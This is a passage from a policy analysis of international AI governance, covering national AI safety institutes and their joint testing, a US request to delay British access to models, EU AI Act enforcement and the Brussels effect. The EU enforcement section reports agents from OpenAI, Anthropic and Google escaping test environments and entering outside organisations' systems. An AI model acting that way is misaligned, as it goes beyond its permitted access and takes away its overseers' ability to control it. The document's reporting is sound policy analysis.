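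Even if it enters into force, the convention would do little about frontier AI. It largely exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, and governments need not apply it to national security. It also lets each member decide how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to companies directly. Ukraine has declared that it will take "other appropriate measures", and the EU has declared that it will rely on its own AI Act. The United States signed the convention under President Biden, and ratifying it would require little that the country does not already do.

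| Instrument | Who takes part | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Nothing; signatories intend to study the risks together |
| Seoul declaration and company commitments, 2024 | Ten countries and the EU; 16 companies | Nothing in law; companies promise to publish safety policies |
| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries, without the United States and Britain | Nothing |
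| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Nothing |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | Open to all UN members | The panel reports every year; states have no duties |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | 21 signatories, one ratification | Protection of human rights in the use of AI, once in force |

Governments have not agreed which models need testing, who should test them, or what result should stop a release. The United States and China have also not accepted any common limit on what their companies may build.

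### Who founded an institute

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes within a week of each other, around the time of the Bletchley summit. The other institutes followed over roughly the next two years.

| Date | Government | Home and legal basis | Funding, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Britain | Part of the science and technology ministry; no law of its own | About $80 million a year |
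| November 2023 | United States | Part of the Commerce Department; no law of its own | $10 million a year |
| February 2024 | Japan | Hosted by a government IT agency | |
| First half of 2024 | European Union | AI Office, set up by a Commission decision; later given enforcement powers by the AI Act | |
| May 2024 | Singapore | An existing university research centre, given a second role | S$50 million, granted to the centre in 2022 |
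| November 2024 | Canada | Part of the industry ministry | C$50 million over five years |
| November 2024 | South Korea | Part of a state research institute; named in the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | |
| January 2025 | France | Coordinates four existing bodies; no legal personality | |
| January 2025 | India | A network of universities and research institutes | |
| Early 2026 | Australia | Part of the industry ministry | A$29.9 million |

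Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar bodies in ten countries besides Britain and say that Britain often helped to set them up. The number depends on what counts as an institute. Singapore gave an existing centre a new title, and France put a common label on agencies with their own work. China also has a counterpart, which works separately from the others.

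The British institute had the largest budget and, by 2025, more than 100 technical staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts American funding at about an eighth of the British figure. Money has mattered less than location because nearly all the companies worth testing are American. By May 2026 the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

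Developers often give the American testers a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. A finished model may refuse to help design a weapon, which leaves testers unable to tell whether it could. With the safeguards off, they can measure what the model can do, then check separately how easily a user could get around the refusals. Outsiders cannot run the first test on a closed model without the company's help.

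### The network and its joint tests

Ten governments launched an international network of the institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya, the only African member, joined without an institute of its own. No Latin American country is a member, and India has not joined.

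Members have run three joint testing exercises. In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 405B to see whether separate teams would get the same results. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it made up facts when summarising a text. Small differences in set-up, such as prompt wording, affected the scores.

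Singapore led the second exercise, which tested the safeguards of two open models in ten languages, from English and Mandarin to Kiswahili and Telugu. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts, covering crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick the models into breaking their rules. A separate AI model graded the answers, and people checked the grades. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and so did the AI grader. A company that tests only in English could overestimate how safe its model is in other languages, and its automated checks might not reveal the problem.

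The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software and websites. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. The teams said they were mainly studying how to run such tests, and they drew few conclusions about the models.

These exercises produced useful knowledge about measurement, but none tested an unreleased frontier model. Only the British and American institutes have jointly tested such models, examining an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. The published accounts of the second and third joint exercises list every network member except the United States as a participant.

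The network finished its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, twenty months after its launch, when members met in Seoul alongside a machine learning conference. That month, participants in a policy dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarised generally agreed that the world also needs independent evaluators outside the government institutes.

### The White House asks for a delay

The British institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. Ministers said in 2024 that they would give the institute and its agreements a basis in statute, but they have not done so. This weakness became obvious in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them.

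According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, an American official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure US systems before the companies shared the models with partners, and that it regarded the models as its own to review first "because they're American companies". The concern has some basis, since a model that can find unknown flaws in software could help an attacker if it leaked, and each extra group of testers adds some risk. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that British testers have found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. American users benefit when companies repair them.

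Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute, saying it was available only to certain American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model. The request had no more legal force than Britain's agreement with the company, yet Anthropic appears to have followed it. A developer depends on its home government for contracts and export permission, among other things. Earlier in the year, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

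The administration then dropped the request, according to a Daily Telegraph story of 11 October that The Straits Times relayed in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say British access resumed after 17 days. That is the interval between the first press report and the reversal, so Britain probably went longer without the model that Anthropic had already withheld. Neither the White House nor the companies explained the change at the time, so it is impossible to credit British diplomacy or any campaign with it.

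Two days later Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their institutes. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says that they will share information about the risks and capabilities of frontier AI and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Such a partnership can spread knowledge that one side already has, but it doesn't give either country access to the next American model.

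Institutes can test a model without the developer's permission if its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are public. The AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Institutes can therefore test models from countries outside their network. But this testing starts after release, when anyone may already have a copy, so it can warn other governments but cannot stop the model from spreading.

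American testers also depend on developers' goodwill. A June 2026 executive order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release and expressly rules out any compulsory licence or approval. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders could not check what the companies had agreed to or whether they were doing it.

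### New names and narrower missions

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute kept its work on weapons, hacking and loss of control, added a team on criminal misuse, and stopped working on bias and freedom of speech. It has no founding law to protect it, but it has lasted under three prime ministers from two parties because each government found it useful.

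The American institute has been renamed twice. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to serve as the main contact for industry, test for national security risks and assess foreign models. It was also to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, although Biden's officials had presented the institute as part of an international safety effort. In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

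The centre's leadership has changed even more often than its name. The administration hired and dismissed one director within days in April 2026. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its evaluations, and OpenAI had urged policymakers to give it more money and support.

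Three of the centre's senior officials were also due to move to the White House in October, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), and to report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Cairncross's office had asked the companies to hold their models back from Britain. Some critics told the Associated Press that political control could lead officials to alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

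Still, the testing outlasted all of this. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but the institute carried on. The companies renegotiated their agreements instead of leaving them. In May 2026 a spokesperson told Axios that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Independence and publication proved much less durable, and other countries need both to rely on American results.

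In December 2025 the network of safety institutes also changed its name, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name helped an American administration that disliked talk of "AI safety" to remain a member. It also makes the network sound more like a scientific association than a group that wants to restrain anyone.

The institutes' shift to a security mission has made their position at home more secure, because every government wants to know whether a new model can break into its networks. It has also made cooperation between them more fragile, because a government that learns of a dangerous capability may prefer to tell its own agencies first, as the White House did in September.

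### Why governments copied the institutes

Ten or so cases are too few for the kind of statistical test that Shipan and Volden ran on smoking rules in 675 cities. The scholarly literature is also young and mostly descriptive. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were all technical bodies inside government that focused on advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. These similarities are consistent with several explanations, so choosing among them depends mainly on the dates and documents.

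The timing counts against learning as the original cause. The American institute was announced before the British one had done anything, and Japan opened its own in February 2024, three months before the British institute published its first substantial test results. Neither government could have been following a proven example. Learning came later and concerned methods. Several other institutes use Inspect, the British institute's free software for running evaluations, and members learned things from the joint exercises that none of them had known at the start. Australia may have learned more before it acted, since it had two years of other countries' experience to study.

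Imitation fits the early record better. Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea all took the British name within about a year, and Singapore and France gave the new role to existing organisations. Summit diplomacy seems to have driven the timing. South Korea opened its institute six months after the Seoul summit. France announced its institute less than two weeks before hosting the Paris summit, and India, which co-chaired that summit, announced its own in the same week as France. But imitation of the leaders cannot explain everything, because Canada and Japan kept the word "safety" after Britain and the United States had dropped it, and Australia adopted it for a new body in late 2025.

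Governments also competed, though more for influence than for investment. Britain is not home to most of the leading developers, but its institute gives it a reason to meet with them. Money is also at stake. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report a government estimate that Britain's AI assurance industry, which tests and certifies AI systems for customers, could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They want Inspect to become the industry's standard tool, partly to give British firms an advantage. China is building its own organisation for cooperation on AI, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026.

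No leading state appears to have used threats or rewards to get others to found institutes. The one clear case of pressure, the American request of September 2026, restricted an institute that already existed.

Much of the apparent diffusion may have a common source. Seven of the eleven governments that agreed on testing at Bletchley, counting the EU as one, had an institute or an equivalent office by the end of 2024, and France and Australia followed. Only Germany and Italy have not joined the network in their own right, although the EU represents them there. These governments had all seen the release of ChatGPT a year before the summit, and the same few companies and researchers were advising them. They also negotiated the Seoul texts together. The institutes were closer to a joint plan among allies than to a British invention that others copied.

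Britain convened the summit and came to it with an institute and a budget, which made the idea easier to recommend. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's report that Britain helped later founders also suggests British influence. But no government says in any public negotiating record that it acted because of the British example. The claim that the British institute caused the others has therefore survived a test that could have ruled it out (a hoop test), but lacks evidence that would confirm it (a smoking gun).

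### Is testing before release a norm?

The spiral model starts from an accepted rule, but officials set up AI safety institutes to check companies before anyone had agreed on a rule for the companies to follow. Risse and Börzel list building administrative capacity as one way to move a state from commitment to compliance, but the governments that founded institutes had not made a commitment that this capacity could help them meet.

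The institutes spread through policy diffusion within a club of governments, and campaigners played a small part. Researchers and AI companies had been warning about the risks, and some researchers joined the new bodies, but no group blocked at home had to seek help abroad. The boomerang and its inverse therefore explain very little of this history.

A later stage of the spiral may partly apply to the United States. In Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation and was impatient with talk of safety. By September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control, Trump was asking the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. In October, his AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. These look like tactical concessions, which critics can quote back at the government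 if it fails to act on them. However, the pressure came from events and American voters, and no transnational network visibly contributed to it.

Shared test methods alone are not a norm, because two laboratories can measure a model's hacking ability in the same way without believing that anyone has a duty to let them. An expectation that developers will let governments test their most capable models before release is closer to a norm, and there is some evidence for it. Five of the leading American developers have signed agreements. Anthropic's statements about Mythos 5.1 also suggest such an expectation, since firms rarely explain themselves in this way if nobody expects anything of them. When Anthropic withheld the model, it did not deny that foreign testers had an interest in it, and said that it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners "as quickly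 as possible".

The expectation is narrow, though, because it covers only access and not what a company must do if the tests go badly. It also competes with the American position that the home government should get access first and decide when others may have it. If China took the same view of its developers, each power would test its own models and neither would have to believe the other's results. The institutes also represent only about ten governments, roughly a twentieth of the world's states, while Finnemore and Sikkink place the tipping point at a third. This small group is still worth taking seriously because it includes the United States, a critical state by any account.

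The institutes perform almost the opposite mix of treaty functions from the weapons treaties. Landmine and cluster munition campaigners obtained a common definition and mutual commitments, but the most capable armies stayed out. The institutes cover the most capable companies fairly well. They also do some of the checking, because their trained outsiders examine the models, though only with the developer's consent and lately with little published in the United States. They have made progress on common methods but have not defined a dangerous model. Their durability has varied by country, and the South Korean institute may prove harder to abolish than the larger British one because it is written into statute. Mutual commitment is missing, since no government has restrained its developers on condition that another does the same.

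In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argued that a loose arrangement of this kind is better than a treaty organisation, because AI changes too fast for a central body and many overlapping networks would be more resilient, since others could carry on if one failed. Their argument holds for research and methods, where the network kept working while the American institute lost its directors. It fails for access to closed frontier models before release, because all the institutes that want it must go to the same few companies, most of them under one government. When that government asked for a delay in September 2026, the other members of the network had nowhere else to get access.

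Britain could require companies that sell there to give access, which is now voluntary. A company might then delay its British release or leave, since Britain is a much smaller market than the EU.

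## The EU AI Act: one jurisdiction's law applied to foreign companies

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to test them and lets regulators demand access. Britain relies on voluntary agreements with developers for both. The EU also has about 450 million people, so companies would lose more business by leaving it than by leaving Britain. Almost all of these companies are American or Chinese, and neither the American nor the Chinese government has accepted the rules.

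EU rules on chemicals and personal data have spread well beyond Europe because companies or governments found it easier to follow them everywhere. This spread is called the Brussels effect. If the same happens with frontier AI rules, one jurisdiction's law could achieve some of what a treaty would.

### From training to a fine

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers AI systems run from abroad if people in the EU use the output. EU product law has long worked this way. A Chinese toymaker, for example, has to meet European safety rules to sell toys in Europe. A foreign developer must also appoint a representative in the EU, which gives regulators someone local to hold to account.

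The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations of a computer. An American company training such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. The company can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite passing the threshold, and the Commission can decide that a model below the threshold does. Training operations are easy to count, but their number is only loosely related to danger because better methods let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computation.

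The company must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks it finds. It must protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The company does not need a licence. It decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but the regulator can challenge that decision.

The Act states these duties in a few lines, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, explains how to meet them. Under its safety chapter, companies should test for four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. A company that signs must give the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model by the time of release. The company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity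 breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral were among the first to sign the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the one on copyright. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties but has to show in some other way that it meets them.

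Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company that withholds information or refuses access to a model. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August sets out how providers must give access and how the Commission appoints independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

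### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to dozens of companies (Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026). The office asked about security, outside testing and how companies monitor their models after release, and it put extra questions to developers of systemic-risk models. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

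By then the Commission had specific incidents to ask about. Over the summer an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude had gained access to three outside organisations' systems during testing. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A week later Google disclosed that a Gemini model had also entered three companies' systems during a test.

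OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had reached any organisations in the EU.

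On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not yet fined anyone under these rules.

The duty to report incidents has had mixed results so far. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the Act, according to an earlier Euractiv report linked in its article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. But according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI filed no report on an escape in May, when its models interacted with the software repository RubyGems. The May incident happened before the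 Commission could impose fines, so OpenAI could dispute any penalty for it on that ground.

These powers are still much stronger than those of the safety institutes. When Anthropic withheld a model from British testers in September, Britain could only wait. The AI Office can reject a company's voluntary answer and demand a better one, and the company can be fined if it refuses.

### The dispute over the research exemption

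The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents, because both happened during tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around the moment a company places something on the market. He said that applying the AI Office's powers to a model still in testing raises "complex interpretive questions".

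The Commission says that the duties on advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until the company retires the model. The Act gives this view some support. A company has to notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will pass the compute threshold, which may be months before release, and the preamble calls for adversarial testing before the model first reaches the market. These provisions would make little sense if the duties began only at release.

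The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". This exclusion may not apply to an agent inside another company's servers, even though the agent is in the real world, because the Act's definition seems to mean trials that a developer chose to run there.

The Commission's case is strongest for a model that its developer later released in Europe. It is much weaker for one kept in-house, because the preamble exempts models used purely for internal processes, so long as no product or service depends on them and nobody's rights are affected. A developer could therefore run its most capable model internally for months with little risk of action by the AI Office. The people who spoke to Bloomberg described another possible argument, that the escapes amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

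Even if the Commission wins this dispute, its toughest sanction, a recall, may not fit the problem, because it cannot recall a model that nobody has bought. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can also say it has shut a model down and is using a different one. He suggested that regulators specify what companies must do to prevent a repeat, such as cutting off internet access until they have fixed the fault. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the legal powers are sufficient but the AI Office lacks the political backing, money and expertise to use them.

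### What the simplification package delayed

In November 2025, before most of the Act had taken effect, the Commission proposed amending it. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Most of the delays it introduced concern "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines by their use, such as sorting job applications, scoring credit or helping the police.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
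|---|---|---|
| Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as machinery | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| National "sandboxes", where companies try out systems under supervision | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| Duties on general-purpose models, including frontier AI | August 2025 | Unchanged |
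| Fines for developers of those models | August 2026 | Unchanged |

The package also weakened a duty to train staff in the use of AI. It added one prohibition, which took effect on 2 December, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delays to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their own authorities. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the changes are largely cosmetic and that the EU "only bought (itself) more time". She had wanted lighter duties on high-risk systems. Many NGOs had the opposite objection, that people whom an algorithm turns down for a job or a loan will wait longer for protection.

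The EU left the frontier rules intact, perhaps because they apply to only a few companies and hardly depend on the missing standards. It has therefore been firmer with foreign AI developers than with the many European banks, employers and manufacturers that use AI.

### Bradford's conditions

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect and gave the fullest account of it in her 2020 book of that title. She distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies apply EU rules to their business worldwide, from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws. The de facto effect often leads to the de jure effect, since a company that already bears the cost of the EU rules may want its competitors at home to bear it too.

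The first of Bradford's five conditions for the de facto effect is a large market. The EU has one for AI, although a developer that earns most of its money in the United States could survive without the EU market. So far the leading American companies have stayed in it.

The second is regulatory capacity, the expertise and legal power to enforce a rule. The Commission now has the legal power, but its expertise is more limited. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, and the British institute has far more technical staff. In June 2026 the Commission also appointed a panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel held a special meeting in October on incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

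Third, the EU must want strict rules, because companies will adopt another country's rules instead if those are stricter. The Act is stricter than the voluntary American arrangements, but the Code asks for much that the leading developers had already promised to do. This overlap makes the Code easier to spread, but it also means that spreading it would change companies' practices less.

Fourth, the rules must apply to something that cannot easily move elsewhere. Bradford's usual example is consumers, because a company cannot avoid EU consumer law by moving its factory. European users of AI stay where they are, so the Act meets this condition for released models, but not for training and internal research, most of which already takes place outside Europe.

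The last condition is that a company finds it impractical or too expensive to run separate versions for Europe and the rest of the world. This condition most clearly separates the duties likely to affect products abroad from those that are not. Training a frontier model costs so much that a developer is unlikely to train a second one for Europe. If tests for the AI Office reveal a dangerous ability and the company trains the model to refuse requests to use it, users in Brazil will probably get the safer model too. But companies can easily limit paperwork and labels to one region, set a separate release date for Europe, or switch a feature off for European users. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung similarly predicted in 2022 a de facto effect for some parts of the proposed Act but not for others.

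Given these conditions, the Brussels effect should be strongest for safety testing of released models and weak for almost everything else. Even this is hard to confirm, because the developers' safety policies have other possible causes. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, before the Act was final, and other companies promised similar policies at the Seoul summit. Meta published its own in February 2025, months before the release of the Code, which it refused to sign. The Act did not create these policies, though it probably makes them harder to abandon. Better evidence would be a safeguard that a company introduced worldwide after the AI Office asked for it, but no company has publicly described one.

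### Laws modelled on the Act

Governments have copied the Act's structure more readily than its penalties. Most governments that passed AI laws took the idea of sorting AI by risk and adapted it to their own industries and politics.

| Country | Similar to the EU Act | Changed | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, law in force since January 2026 | Special duties for sensitive uses; safety duties above a compute threshold; local representatives for large foreign companies | Threshold of 10²⁶ operations; fines of at most 30 million won (about $20,000) | Banned practices |
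| Brazil, bill passed by the Senate in December 2024 | Levels of risk; banned practices; fines linked to revenue | More rights for individuals; payment for copyrighted works used in training | High-risk status for social media recommendations |
| Japan, law of 2025 | Very little | Companies have a general duty to cooperate with government policy | Levels of risk, bans and fines |

South Korea's parliament merged 19 bills into its AI Basic Act and passed it in December 2024, six months after the EU finished its own law. Both laws apply to foreign companies and require them to manage the risks of very large models. But the Korean compute threshold is ten times the European one and matches the figure in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which suggests that Korean officials took part of their rule for these models from the US. The EU may have borrowed from the US too, since it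 settled on a compute threshold only weeks after Biden's order.

The South Korean government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Even the maximum fine would be negligible for a frontier developer. The government wants South Korea to be a leading AI power, and it seems to have wanted a law that looked complete without discouraging investment.

Brazil's bill is closer to the EU Act. The committee of jurists that drafted it in 2022 had studied foreign rules, including the EU's proposal, and Brazil had already modelled its data protection law on Europe's. CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society organisations, credits Brazilian groups with pushing back against an earlier, much less strict bill that industry favoured (*Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*). The EU's example gave these groups something specific to ask for instead. This is probably the clearest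 case of the Act helping advocates in another country. The Senate nonetheless removed social media algorithms from the high-risk list, and in 2026 the bill was still not law. According to CIVICUS, companies had stepped up their pressure on lawmakers.

Vietnam and Kazakhstan also passed laws in late 2025 that classify AI by level of risk. India, Singapore and Saudi Arabia have relied mainly on non-binding principles. Canada's bill, which would have regulated "high-impact" systems, lapsed in January 2025 when its parliament was suspended. None of the laws that have passed lets a regulator impose penalties on frontier developers comparable to the EU's.

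A European-style law therefore needs groups in the country to defend it against corporate lobbying, and such groups are scarce. Only 17 per cent of the civil society organisations that answered CIVICUS's survey try to influence how AI is developed, used or regulated. The rest mostly lack money, staff with the right skills, or the freedom to criticise their government.

### What civil society groups won and lost

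About 150 civil society groups, many of them focused on human rights, worked together on the Act. Business outnumbered civil society from the start. The Commission's first public consultation drew 352 responses from companies and their associations and 160 from civil society.

In *Beyond Code* (Ki, Long and colleagues, 2024), a student study at the Geneva Graduate Institute, members of participating groups said that the technical discussions were hard to follow and that they struggled to be heard in formal consultations. The study concludes that they had more influence by setting the agenda through advocacy and public pressure. It draws on only six interviews, which also covered the Council of Europe's convention, but its conclusion fits the outcome, since the campaign did best on subjects the public could easily understand.

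The final Act bans social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition at work and in schools. Public bodies must assess the effect of many high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them. People can complain to a regulator and ask for an explanation of some decisions. The Commission's original proposal contained few of these protections.

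The groups lost most of their arguments with interior ministries. They wanted a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places, but the police may still use it to look for missing people or suspects in serious crimes, or to prevent an attack. Emotion recognition remains legal at borders. Police and migration authorities register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. Since 2025 the groups have had to defend what they won, and the simplification package has postponed much of it.

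The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the member states added one after ChatGPT appeared. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy asked for self-regulation instead, partly to protect the French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha. Safety researchers and campaigners argued for binding duties, but ChatGPT's fame probably did at least as much to get them into the Act.

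The boomerang pattern explains little of this, because the campaigners worked inside the EU, which made the law, and needed no foreign allies. The Act affects other countries mainly because foreign companies must comply with it to sell in the EU market, and because other governments imitate it.

### Withheld products and American pressure

Companies can respond to a strict rule by keeping a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its open models that could process images from users in the EU, and Apple delayed its AI features there by several months. Meta's complaint was mostly about data protection law and Apple's was about competition law, although both decisions are often cited against the AI Act. They show that a company can treat Europe separately without changing the product for anyone else, which weakens Bradford's last condition.

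The American government is a more serious obstacle than the companies. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules, he said, discriminated against American technology. CIVICUS says the Commission proposed its delays under pressure from his administration and the technology industry. That is plausible, but dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a pause in July 2025, and the standards were late. The package also did not change the rules that burden American frontier developers most, which would be odd if American threats were the main cause.

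A direct conflict over access would test the EU more severely. The White House could ask American companies to keep new models from the AI Office, as it did with British testers. A developer would then have to choose between a European fine and angering its own government. Most would probably obey Washington and delay the European release, unless the EU were willing to accept a trade dispute over a few months' access, a willingness the Commission has not yet had to show.

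### Military uses and the missing commitment

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company supplies them. Under the EU treaties, national security remains the responsibility of each member state. A company that sells the same model to hospitals and to an army must follow the rules for the civilian version, but the army's use is exempt. The Act therefore contains nothing that campaigners against autonomous weapons can use, except perhaps its definitions.

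In civilian AI, the Act does more of what a treaty would do than any safety institute does. It defines which models need special care, although only by a presumption based on compute. It covers the most capable American developers as long as they sell in Europe, and it gives an outside body the legal right to check on them. It is also fairly durable, since repeal would need a Commission proposal and the agreement of Parliament and a large majority of member states. But the same institutions postponed much of the Act within two years after it entered into force.

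The Act binds 27 countries to one another, and only one of them, France, has a developer near the frontier. The United States and China have promised nothing in return. Other countries may benefit from safer models without passing any law, but they cannot read the reports that developers send to Brussels or require the Commission to investigate, and they have no vote on whether the EU relaxes the rules.

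## Technical standards: how voluntary rules become binding

The EU's AI Act is not law in the United States or China, but experts from both countries write AI standards in the same committee as Europeans. A technical standard is a published document setting out an agreed way to make, test or manage something. Nobody has to follow one unless a law or contract requires it, but in practice companies often have little choice. Some researchers therefore see standards as a way to get common AI rules without a treaty.

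### Who writes the standards and who votes

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva, jointly run the main international committee for AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. According to ISO, the committee was created in 2017 and its secretariat is the American National Standards Institute. China has belonged from the start and hosted the first meeting in 2018. By December 2020 the committee had 31 participating members, which vote, and 16 observers. It had published six standards by then and has published several dozen since.

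Each member is a country's standards body. China's is a government agency, and the United States' is a private association. A campaigner or company that wants to propose an international standard usually has to persuade one of these bodies first, so they are the domestic entry point.

India, for example, participates through LITD 30, the Bureau of Indian Standards committee that serves as the national "mirror" of SC 42. If India submits a proposal, the participating members vote on whether to start work, and at least five must promise to supply experts. Those experts write a draft, and each country's mirror committee comments on it. The main vote lasts 12 weeks. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, according to an ISO guide (2020).

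One country cannot block an AI standard the way Russia can block a text in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It also has less reason to try, because a government that loses the vote on a standard can ignore the result.

Some countries use this procedure better than others. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli found that European firms had more influence than American ones on international product standards. Each European country had a single coordinated system that gave firms early notice of upcoming standards and produced one national position, whereas American firms worked through many competing organisations. A campaign would have a similar advantage in a country with one well-organised mirror committee.

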